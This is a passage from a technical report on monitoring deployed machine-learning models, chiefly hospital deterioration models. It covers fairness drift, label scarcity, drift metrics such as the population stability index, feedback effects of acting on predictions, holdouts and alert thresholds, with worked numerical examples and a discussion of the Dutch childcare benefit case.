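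*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that lets people check the results as often as they like. Imagine a sceptic who starts with €1 and bets that the model favours majority patients. In each round she sees one deteriorating patient from the majority and one from the minority. If she stakes half her money, she wins that amount when the model flags only the majority patient, loses it when the model flags only the minority patient, and otherwise breaks even.

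If sensitivity is the same for both groups, she is equally likely to win or lose, and on average she gains nothing. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her money ever reaches €20 is then at most 5%, however long she plays. The hospital can check her balance every day and investigate if it reaches €20.

When sensitivity is 80% for the majority and 50% for the minority, she wins 40% of rounds and loses 10%. She needs roughly 32 rounds to reach €20, which takes about a month and a half at the rate minority cases arrive. If sensitivity for the minority is 70%, she wins 24% and loses 14%, and even with the best fixed stake she needs roughly 225 rounds, or eleven months. The actual method adjusts the stake as results come in. It solves the problem of checking results repeatedly, but the hospital still has to wait for enough patients. Chugg and colleagues demonstrated the method on credit, census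 and insurance datasets, not in a running service.

A hospital may not know in advance which group to worry about. The method of Singh and colleagues first tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size. This needs less data than finding the exact group. If performance has fallen that much, a second stage looks for changes in particular inputs that could explain the fall. It keeps an explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave many possible explanations. The method does not check groups below the chosen size.

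*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes another approach, by Cherian and Candès, that bounds performance for many groups at once. The paper also argues for fairness measures that encourage developers to gather more data. A rule that passes every group with inconclusive results discourages this, because a developer can pass by collecting little data.

### Fairness drift

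A system that performs equally well across groups at launch may not continue to do so. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defined fairness drift as a change in performance that differs between groups, and asked when such drift should lead a hospital to pause a tool. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), organisations typically audit a system at launch and rarely afterwards. Two widely used toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, each produce a report that covers only a single point in time.

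Davis and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on fairness drift among these works. They used records of 1.74 million operations at VA facilities from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

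Each model ran in two versions, one left unchanged and one updated whenever its calibration got worse across the whole population. The mortality model was updated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

The pneumonia model's accuracy declined for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Updates returned this gap to about its initial size in the readmission model and slowed its growth in the mortality model. They had no measurable effect on it in the pneumonia model, although the paper's discussion reports that they helped somewhat.

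Monitoring only the gap between groups can be misleading, as the pneumonia model's calibration shows. Without updates, calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed. By that measure the model became fairer, even though calibration had improved for neither group. Updating the model helped men more than women, so the gap in later years was larger than it was without updates. A hospital would have to look at each group's calibration separately to tell these cases apart.

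The models were never in use, so the study is not evidence of harm to patients. Davis and colleagues call it exploratory. They judged many trends by eye, and their only correction for the large number of comparisons was a stricter P value limit of 0.01. They also could not say anything about smaller racial groups. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had 11,396 operations in the ten years of monitoring. At the overall death rate of about 1%, that is about 114 deaths, or about three a quarter. A decade of national data would be just about enough for one test of the kind worked out above.

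Some measures can change even when the model recognises illness as well as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies cases where an outcome becomes more common in one group while the signs of it stay the same. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, and 5% of patients in each deteriorate. It flags 13.5% of each group. If the rate in one group rises to 10%, the model flags 17% of that group. A team that requires equal shares of flags would see a new disparity, even though sensitivity and specificity are still equal across the groups. Teams need to decide beforehand whether equal flag rates or equal sensitivity matters for the decision at hand. Roy and colleagues suggest comparing missed cases for sepsis, where delayed treatment can kill.

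### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its officials should review by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, and in December 2021 the regulator fined it €2.75 million for this and related violations.

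Officials checked the individual applications with the highest scores, but they could not tell from single files whether mistakes fell mainly on one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 correct applications from Dutch parents and 100 of 1,000 from other parents. Non-Dutch parents are then five times as likely to be wrongly flagged (10% against 2%), yet the overall rate is only 2.7%, and two thirds of the mistakes that officials see concern Dutch parents. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the rates for the two groups, and the tax authority had the data to do so.

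The regulator investigated whether the tax authority could lawfully use nationality. Its findings do not establish how often the model wrongly flagged each group, so the model's share of the damage remains uncertain. Much of the damage came from what happened after a review, when parents had to repay whole years of benefit over small errors. Better monitoring of the model would not have changed the rules that required this. A parliamentary inquiry criticised those rules in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

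### Whether to record protected attributes

A model can treat groups unequally without receiving data on protected attributes, such as ethnicity, religion or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Other inputs, such as a patient's neighbourhood or past use of care, carry some of the same information. Davis and colleagues did not give their models race as an input, but the pneumonia model still got worse faster for Black patients. They could discover this only because the VA records race. The Dutch case can be read as an argument against holding such data, because the tax authority could not have fed nationality into its model without having it.

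Nobody can directly measure a disparity between groups without records of who belongs to them. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a model based on Jordanian health records, which do not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status. Its developers could therefore compare results only by sex. Sensitivity was 90% for men and 76% for women, while specificity was 49% for men and 80% for women. Differences between ethnic groups in Jordan could be equally large, but nobody could detect them from these records.

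Organisations sometimes guess attributes such as ethnicity from names or addresses to avoid asking people, but wrong guesses tend to shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 50% for minority patients and 80% for majority patients. If a third of the patients whom a hospital assigns to the minority group really belong to the majority, the measured sensitivity for the minority group is 60%, even if the errors are otherwise random. The guesses are also personal data, and patients may object more to a hospital guessing their ethnicity than to being asked about it.

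The argument against collecting the data is that someone may steal them, or a later manager may decide to use them as a model input. Organisations also keep data longer than they need to. The Dutch regulator found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for 1.4 million people, years after it should have deleted them. A hospital can reduce these risks by storing the attribute apart from the model's inputs and giving the monitoring team only counts for each group, but even counts may identify people in very small groups.

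On balance, the argument for collecting ethnicity data is stronger where a model's mistakes can do serious harm and the groups are large enough to test. If a group will have only three cases a year, recording its members' ethnicity exposes them to the risks of collection but barely helps the hospital detect a failure.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and a law that serves a substantial public interest can provide another. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a hospital can more easily use them for monitoring, but it still needs a lawful basis.

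The EU's AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, lets providers (roughly, what this text calls developers) of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary for that purpose. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict and document access, not pass the data to others, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

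Article 10(5) suits a one-off audit better than years of monitoring, because fairness drift can appear after the provider has deleted the data. It also doesn't mention deployers, who usually hold the records of what happened to people. EU legislators have since amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment would have extended the exception to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. A deployer that wants to rely on the exception should check the amended text, and must comply with the GDPR either way.

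## Judging performance without reliable outcomes

The calculations so far depend on the hospital eventually learning which patients deteriorated. Many organisations learn the outcome late, at great expense or not at all, so they judge the model by a substitute measure. Every common substitute can stay steady while the model gets worse, or change while the model works as well as before.

### Late, costly and missing labels

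A label is the correct answer for one case, such as whether a patient died. A delay in getting labels limits how quickly anyone can detect a fault by measuring performance. Suppose a hospital's model predicts death within 90 days, and a fault on 1 January makes it miss 100 more deaths a month. The first complete outcomes after the fault arrive in April, when the model has already missed about 300 extra deaths. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, therefore describes performance measurement as better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring.

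Judging a model by the outcomes that have arrived so far can make it look less accurate than it is. Suppose a lender's model rates 150 loans as risky. If 24 of them have defaulted after three months and 80 after a year, the share of risky ratings proved right rises from 16% to 53%. The lender could compare these loans with older ones at the same age, which works unless the timing of defaults changes. If a recession made borrowers default sooner, the model would look better than it is.

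For other tasks, nobody knows the outcome until a specialist examines the case. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and flags 1,350. Specialists check every flagged scan and find 400 true cases. They can't check all of the other 8,650, so they check a random 500 and find six missed cases. Scaling up to all the unflagged scans gives an estimated 104 missed cases and a sensitivity of 79%. Because this estimate is based on only six missed cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 64% to 91%. A monthly chart that shows only the 79% leaves out this uncertainty. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

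A sample can also stop representing the population. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men. Each month it checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women, and finds that 7 of the men's and 2 of the women's are wrong, or 9% overall. If the population changes to 90% women and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9%, although the true figure is now about 19%. (The paper prints 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from its own counts.)

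Software can produce labels more cheaply, for example by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' reports, but its labels may become less accurate. Kore and colleagues cite evidence that doctors write more negatively about obese patients. If a hospital starts to see more of these patients, the labelling software may make more mistakes. The hospital could then wrongly blame the monitored model, or fail to notice that it has got worse too.

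Teams also use proxies that arrive sooner than the true outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90 days. It warns that such proxies can add noise or become less reliable over time. A hospital might, for example, count transfers to intensive care as a proxy for deterioration. When intensive care is full, transfers fall even if patients are just as ill. And if doctors transfer some patients because the model flagged them, the model will look more accurate than it is. The hospital can check the proxy only by collecting some true outcomes. Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies as one of six directions for future work.

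When no outcomes are available, teams rely on what they know about the subject. One team in the focus groups run by Leest and colleagues expects about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive, and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. In five of the seven groups, much of this knowledge remained in people's heads. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose colleagues tell the team when an output looks odd. Such checks can catch strange results, but they can miss a large increase in mistakes if the predictions still look plausible.

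### Input drift and concept drift

Let x stand for the inputs that a model receives and y for the outcome. P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(y | x) gives the chance of each outcome for a given combination. Together they describe all the data, because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). With 0 for the baseline period and 1 for the present, the two kinds of drift are:

- Input drift: P₁(x) ≠ P₀(x). The hospital sees different patients from before.
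- Concept drift: P₁(y | x) ≠ P₀(y | x). Patients with the same records now have a different chance of deteriorating.

Dolin and colleagues use stricter definitions, in which P(y | x) stays the same during input drift (which they call covariate shift) and P(x) stays the same during concept drift. Real changes often combine the two. In a flu season, for example, flu becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Statisticians call this label shift, because P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A hospital then sees more patients with a fever, so P(x) changes, and a given patient with a fever is more likely to have flu, so P(y | x) changes too.

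Roschewitz and colleagues found that mistaking covariate shift for a change in disease prevalence can lead to a recalibration that makes the model's probabilities worse, according to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review from August 2026.

Teams need labels to detect concept drift when P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not. Unlabelled data contain information only about P(x), so no test on them can detect such a change, however large the sample.

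### The population stability index

A widely used measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). A team divides an input into bins, such as age bands, and compares the share of cases in each bin now (p) with the share at baseline (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive otherwise. Suppose half of the hospital's patients used to be under 65 and half were older, and now 60% are older. The index is

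(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04.

If the model works equally well in both age bands, this shift leaves its accuracy unchanged. If its sensitivity is 70% for older patients and 90% for younger ones, and both groups deteriorate equally often, overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 78%. If the shift had been towards younger patients instead, sensitivity would have risen to 82% and the index would still be 0.04. The index measures how much the inputs changed, but not whether the change helps or harms performance.

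Now suppose the same kinds of patients arrive as before, but the hospital adopts a new treatment protocol. Each month, the protocol prevents 100 deteriorations among patients the model flags, but its side effects cause 100 among patients the model does not flag. The model uses only data recorded at admission, before treatment begins, so its inputs don't change.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
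| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 300 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Patients flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| PSI of every input | 0 | 0 |

The model now misses twice as many patients, but the index is zero for every input. It is also zero for the model's scores, because the same inputs produce the same scores.

The index can miss even input drift, because teams usually compute it for one input at a time and so don't see changes in how inputs combine. For example, the hospital could have as many old patients and as many women as before, but most of the old patients could now be women.

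Small samples can cause false alarms in the population stability index. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that these were often raised with fewer than about 200 cases per batch. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With ten bins, a large baseline and no real change, the index averages about 9/n for a batch of n cases. Many teams treat a value above 0.1 as worth investigating. Under these conditions, the probability of exceeding 0.1 is about 35% for a batch of 100 and about 2% for a batch of 200.

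### Do drift alarms track real performance loss?

Drift alarms could still be useful if performance usually fell when they went off. Medical researchers have tested this with several kinds of change, and their results differ.

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Ontario, Canada, and a model that looks for 14 findings. They compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one, and repeated this as time passed. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected drift, after a delay. The model's AUROC hardly changed. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

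Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. Measured performance had not fallen, but that does not show the alarm was false. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings used to measure performance, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The AUROC could therefore stay the same even if the model was no help with the new disease.

The same study found that drift tests can need a lot of data. In one experiment, the researchers added men to the newer set of X-rays. With 500 images in each set, the test never came close to significance, and with 4,000 it detected the change only when the added men made up 40% of the set. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The test's sensitivity also varied by age group. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected patients over 65 only when the addition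 reached 30%.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) asked whether an alarm means harm. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and gave them to two models. One drift test used each model's internal representation, the numbers the model computes from an image before its final layer. This test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of model and alteration. A second test, which used the model's outputs, raised an alarm in 52%.

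They then changed the internal representation only in directions that the final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, so performance could not change. The first test still raised an alarm in all six trials, while the second raised none. Such changes also make up much of ordinary drift. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the representation (measured by squared distance) was in directions that could not affect the five outputs they studied.

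Changes in the model's outputs predicted one kind of harm fairly well, a rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The best signal, the shift in average predicted probabilities, had a typical error of 0.007, against 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. However, the same signal did worse than that guess at predicting a loss of AUROC, where a signal from the model's internal representation did best. A team therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before choosing a drift test.

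Badea and colleagues made all the alterations with software, so their alarm rates may not apply to changes in real hospitals. Their two models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 they had set, and they disclose that they kept the models anyway. Two further models with AUROCs above 0.75 gave the same result for changes that the final layer ignores. When the researchers shifted the outputs of those two models directly, the larger shifts worsened the Brier score, but the test on the internal representation raised no alarm.

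Other studies have found drift and poor performance together. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their drift test, which uses the model's outputs and needs no labels, detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The drift test detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin.

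Here too, the harm depended on the measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether flags are correct, fell by 0.26. They chose situations in which they expected harm, so a hospital can't use their results to estimate how often an alarm on an ordinary day will prove harmless.

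Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, grouped the years 2008 to 2019 by the similarity of a Boston hospital's data and, separately, by how well models trained on one year's data worked on another's. The two groupings matched more closely than expected by chance. Both mainly separated the years before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, so the evidence comes largely from one event. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a study of X-rays of feeding tubes, also found that performance fell where its tests detected drift, most clearly when the images came from another manufacturer's machines.

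Drift tests therefore seem most useful for deciding when to collect labels. Kore and colleagues recommend using them this way in hospitals that can't get labels promptly. A hospital with the staff to check 500 records a month might check 100 random records every month and save the remaining checks for months when a drift test raises an alarm. It still needs the monthly sample because a change like the new treatment protocol would never trigger an alarm.

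### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods go further and estimate performance itself. The simplest uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30% should deteriorate. Suppose the scores of the hospital's 1,350 flagged patients add up to 400, and those of the other patients add up to 100. The estimated sensitivity is then 400 out of 500, or 80%.

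This method can work under input drift. If more old patients arrive, their scores enter the sums and change the estimate. But the scores have to be right for each kind of patient, not only on average. If the model underestimates the risk for old patients and overestimates it for young ones, the errors may cancel out at baseline but not after the mix of patients changes. The method fails under concept drift. After the new treatment protocol, the scores are the same as before, so the estimate is still 80% when the true sensitivity is 60%.

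Another method assumes label shift. If a share π of patients deteriorate, the share that the model flags should be

sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% and flags 17% of patients, the hospital can solve for π, the proportion of patients who deteriorate, and get 10%. But this assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed, which is what the hospital wants to find out. In the example of silent failure at the start of this report, sensitivity fell to 60% and the model flagged 12.5% of patients. The formula would give a π of about 3.6%, or 357 deteriorating patients, when there were really 500. The hospital could then mistake the model's failure for a month in which fewer patients deteriorated.

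More elaborate methods compare the predictions of several models, or train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues point out that all such methods can fail because a shift may change the proxy without changing the errors, or the reverse. Their own error-predicting model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors between images. They attribute this to the weakness of the model they trained and do not count it as evidence against the method.

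A team can test a performance estimator on past periods for which labels have since arrived. This would show how accurate it was during earlier changes, though the next change may be of a different kind.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals monitor medical AI too casually, through occasional manual checks of average performance. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. (The review was about gaps in reporting, so some makers may have plans that they did not publish.)

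They propose a series of statistical tests with known error rates. One asks whether the data have changed, with "no change" as the assumption that the evidence has to overturn. The next asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital chooses according to how large a drop would matter to patients. If M₀ is performance at baseline and M₁ is performance now, the competing hypotheses are:

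- H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (any fall is tolerable)
- H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the fall is too large)

If performance has fallen too far, the hospital looks for the most affected subgroups, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. An alternative test compares current performance with a fixed minimum, which suits a regulator who has set one.

Suppose baseline sensitivity is 80% and the hospital tolerates a fall of five points. If the model flags 70 of 100 deteriorating patients, the hospital can conclude at the usual 5% level that sensitivity has fallen, but not that it has fallen by more than five points. It could conclude that only if the model flagged 67 or fewer. Testing against the tolerated fall keeps staff from investigating changes that are real but too small to matter.

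Dolin and colleagues also say the test is particularly useful for showing that a model has kept up its performance. Their choice of H₀ does not support this, because a hospital with few labels will hardly ever reject H₀. With only ten deteriorating patients, a model whose sensitivity had fallen to 60% would pass about five times out of six. To show good performance, the hospital would have to assume that performance has fallen too far and require evidence against that assumption. If sensitivity is still 80%, the hospital would need about 440 deteriorating patients for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 75%. The whole hospital sees that many in less than a month, but it would take 22 months to see that many in the minority group from the previous section.

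The order of the tests also matters, because in the workflow Dolin and colleagues propose, a significant change in the data triggers the performance test. Their first tests include one for concept drift, but it requires labels. A hospital that skipped it to save money and tested only the inputs would never trigger the performance test after the new treatment protocol.

One suggestion for reducing the number of labels is to choose which cases to label, such as those where the model is least certain. Models often make more mistakes on these cases. But the patients harmed by the new protocol have low scores, which look like confident predictions of safety, so this method would miss them. The chosen cases would also no longer be a random sample, so the hospital could not simply take their average. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that choose cases for labelling and still keep the test's error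 rate valid.

The guarantees hold only if the tests' assumptions are true. The tests assume that patients within each period are independent draws from the same population, but an outbreak can fill a ward with similar cases, and one patient may appear several times. The input test also assumes that P(y | x) has not changed, which Dolin and colleagues admit is usually impossible to verify without a further test. Their framework does not cover generative AI, and their position paper presents label scarcity, affected subgroups and gradual decline as open problems.

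### Outcomes that the model changes

Even complete and timely labels can mislead when people act on the model's predictions. The hospital bought its model so that staff could treat flagged patients before they got worse. Suppose the staff succeed with half of the 400 flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated.

| | Nobody acts on flags | Staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 200 |
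| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of flags proved right | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 88% |

Every performance measure in the table is worse, even though the model is as good as before and 200 patients have avoided a crisis. If staff prevented 90% of the deteriorations the model flagged, it would look worse still: apparent sensitivity would be 29%, and only 3% of flags would be followed by a deterioration. Switching the model off because of these figures would then raise the number of deteriorations from 140 a month to 500. Retraining the model on these outcomes would also be risky, because the data would count patients whom staff had saved as patients who were never in danger.

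Apparent performance can rise while both the model and patient care get worse. Suppose the model's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and staff stop acting on its flags at the same time. Measured sensitivity would rise from 67% to 70%, while deteriorations increased from 300 to 500 a month. The hospital would notice the problem only if it also tracked total deteriorations and what staff did about each flag.

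These distortions have the opposite effect to the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier, which made the model look better because doctors withheld treatment from flagged patients. Testing flagged patients more often than others can also make a model look better. Suppose a disease goes unrecorded unless somebody tests for it, and doctors test every flagged patient but only half of the others. The hospital finds only 50 of the 100 cases the model misses, so apparent sensitivity is 400 out of 450, or 89%, when true sensitivity is 400 out of 500, or 80%. A hospital where doctors both treat and test flagged patients more than others may not know whether its figure is too high or too low.

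### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In some systems, acting on a prediction makes it impossible to observe the outcome that would have tested it. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Statisticians call such outcomes censored. This problem came up in three of the seven focus groups run by Leest and colleagues. For example, when a system recommends one item, nobody sees how the user would have responded to another, and early help for patients at risk changes who returns to hospital.

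A lender can measure how many approved customers default, but not how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If its model begins to reject good applicants, the default rate among approved customers may stay the same or even fall.

One team, at an industrial technology company, asks customers whether its interventions were appropriate. This is a direct way to learn about false alarms, but customers may not know what would have happened without the intervention. A doctor reviewing a treated patient's record has the same difficulty, and knowing that the model flagged the patient may influence the doctor's judgement. Another team wanted customer feedback, but its product had no way to collect it.

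#### Randomised holdouts

Two teams, in financial technology and e-commerce, use holdouts. They compute predictions for everyone but do not act on them for a small part of the population. If a team chooses the holdout at random, its members should resemble everyone else on average, so their outcomes show how good the predictions are. The team can also compare these outcomes with those of the people it did act on, to see whether the system as a whole helps. In the hospital example, 5% of holdout patients would deteriorate, compared with 3% of the others.

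Hiding flags to measure a model's performance can harm many patients. Suppose the hospital hides them for a random 10% of patients. About 50 of these patients deteriorate each month, including 40 whom the model flagged, and staff could have saved half of those 40. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes 109 deteriorating patients, as calculated earlier, so the hospital needs a little over two months. In that time, about 44 patients whom staff could have saved deteriorate. With a 1% holdout, the number would be about the same, because collecting 109 cases would take 22 months.

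Few hospitals could justify a holdout for a model they know saves patients. The argument for one is much stronger when nobody knows whether acting on the flags helps, because treatment has its own risks and most flags are false alarms. A hospital can also run the model silently before launch, as the children's hospital in Philadelphia did. A silent run provides undistorted outcomes without taking help away from anyone, but it can't detect a decline that begins after launch.

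A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, perhaps limiting this to small loans and to applicants just below the cut-off. The results would then not apply to the applicants whom the model rates worst. The lender would mostly lose money, but some of these borrowers would also end up with a debt they can't repay.

Leest and colleagues found that regulation and business risk kept two other teams, one at a bank and one at the industrial technology company, from withholding action. Other work also took priority over experiments, partly because experiments were expensive.

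Holdouts also have statistical problems. Hospital staff may learn from the flags they see and become more alert to similar patients in the holdout, or they may spend less time on holdout patients because they are busy with flagged ones. Either would distort the comparison. Hiding the flags for whole wards instead of individual patients reduces this distortion, but wards differ, so the hospital would need many of them.

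#### Causal adjustment

A hospital that can't withhold treatment may still have some flagged patients whom staff did not treat. Causal adjustment uses these patients to estimate what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. Suppose staff have time to treat only half of the 1,350 flagged patients and choose them at random. If about 200 of the 675 untreated patients deteriorate, the hospital can double this to estimate that 400 flagged patients would have deteriorated without any treatment. Adding the 100 missed cases makes 500 in total, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%.

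But staff don't choose at random. If they treat the patients who look sickest, only 100 of the untreated patients might deteriorate. Doubling that gives 200, and the estimated sensitivity is 67%. The hospital can correct for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. It can't correct for what a nurse noticed at the bedside and never wrote down, or tell from the data how much that matters.

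Adjustment also becomes unreliable when staff treat nearly everyone. If they treat 95% of a certain kind of patient, each untreated patient has to represent 20, and a few unusual cases can determine the result. If they treat all of them, there is nobody to compare with. At minimum, the hospital needs a record of who saw each flag and what they did. Causal graphs are a related technique for tracing why data have shifted, but none of the focus group participants used them in a live system.

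## Thresholds that produce too many alerts or too few

After choosing what to measure, a team must decide how large a change should trigger an alert. Naveed and colleagues point out in their review that the right threshold depends on the system's goals and setting. A threshold that is too tight produces so many false alerts that people miss the real faults, while one that is too loose lets real faults pass without an alert.

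### From a measured change to an alert

Suppose a hospital's model uses 200 input features, such as age and blood pressure. Each night a program compares the day's values of each feature with a baseline. A statistical test gives each feature a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, here 1%, the program marks the feature as changed. It may then drop some of the marked features, such as those that were normal again the next day, and it sends a message about the rest. Somebody has to read the message and decide whether to investigate.

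When nothing has changed, each test has a 1% chance of a false alert. With 200 tests, the hospital gets an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alerts a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Features often move together, so the false alerts cluster on some days, but the average is still two a day.

If one real fault occurs each month and the tests catch it nine times in ten, the hospital gets about 60 false alerts and 0.9 true ones in 30 days. About 1.5% of alerts (0.9 ÷ 60.9) are therefore true. The tests are rather good, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, but most alerts are false because real faults are rare compared with the 6,000 tests a month.

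Checking alerts can be worthwhile even when few of them are real. If an engineer needs half an hour to check an alert, at a cost of €50, the hospital pays about €3,400 for each fault it finds. That is cheap for a fault that would make the model miss dozens of patients. But this only works if the engineer checks the sixtieth alert as carefully as the first. If engineers ignore nine in ten alerts at random, the chance that they investigate a real fault falls from 90% to 9%.

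### Large samples make trivial changes significant

More data would seem to help, but with a fixed significance level it makes the problem worse. A common test for numerical features is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value, it compares the share of records at or below that value in the two samples, and it takes the largest gap as the distance between them. With n records in each sample, the distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

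1.36 × √(2/n).

With 10,000 records in each sample, this critical distance is about 0.019. With a million, it is about 0.0019, so the test can raise an alert when the share of customers under 40 rises from 50% to 50.3%.

Suppose customers' ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. With 10,000 records in each sample, the average age has to move by about a year for the test to raise an alert. With a million, a move of five weeks is enough. The average age of any real business's customers probably changes by that much from one season to the next, so the test would keep raising alerts. These alerts would be statistically correct, because the populations really are different, but the differences would be too small to be worth reading about.

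A small p-value therefore answers a question that the team did not need to ask. Leest and colleagues add that neither the source of a change in the data nor its size tells a team whether to intervene, since even internal errors range from harmless to critical. (Whether drift implies worse performance is a separate question, which the previous section discussed.)

### Loose thresholds miss slow declines

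Teams that tire of false alerts can often reduce them easily by loosening the threshold. But a looser threshold can also miss real problems, and these misses are hard to notice because no alert arrives.

If the hospital with 500 deteriorating patients a month and a baseline sensitivity of 80% raises an alert whenever monthly sensitivity is more than three points below the baseline, it gets a false alert about once every 21 months. With a tolerance of five points, it gets one about every 30 years. But if sensitivity falls by half a point each month, the wider tolerance delays detection. With the three-point tolerance, the hospital has a better than even chance of an alert by the fourth month, when the model has missed about 25 more patients than it would have at the baseline. With the five-point tolerance, this takes until the eighth month, when the model has missed about 90 more. The wider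 tolerance therefore avoids a false alert every couple of years, but lets the model miss about 65 more patients in a single slow decline before an alert becomes likely.

A moving baseline can hide the decline altogether. If the hospital compares each month with the one before, the drop is half a point, while the standard error of the comparison is about 2.6 points. After a year, sensitivity is down to 74% and the model has missed about 195 extra patients, but no month looks much worse than the last. Moving baselines adapt to seasons and growth, so it makes sense to keep one and use a fixed baseline beside it.

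### What engineers do with their alerts

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for a study published in 2022 and, in a later version, as *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). False alerts were the engineers' most common complaint about data errors. Many of their teams had placed alerts on every input and output column, using fixed bounds to catch obvious errors and distances between past and current data to catch subtle ones. With so many metrics, at least one was nearly always out of bounds.

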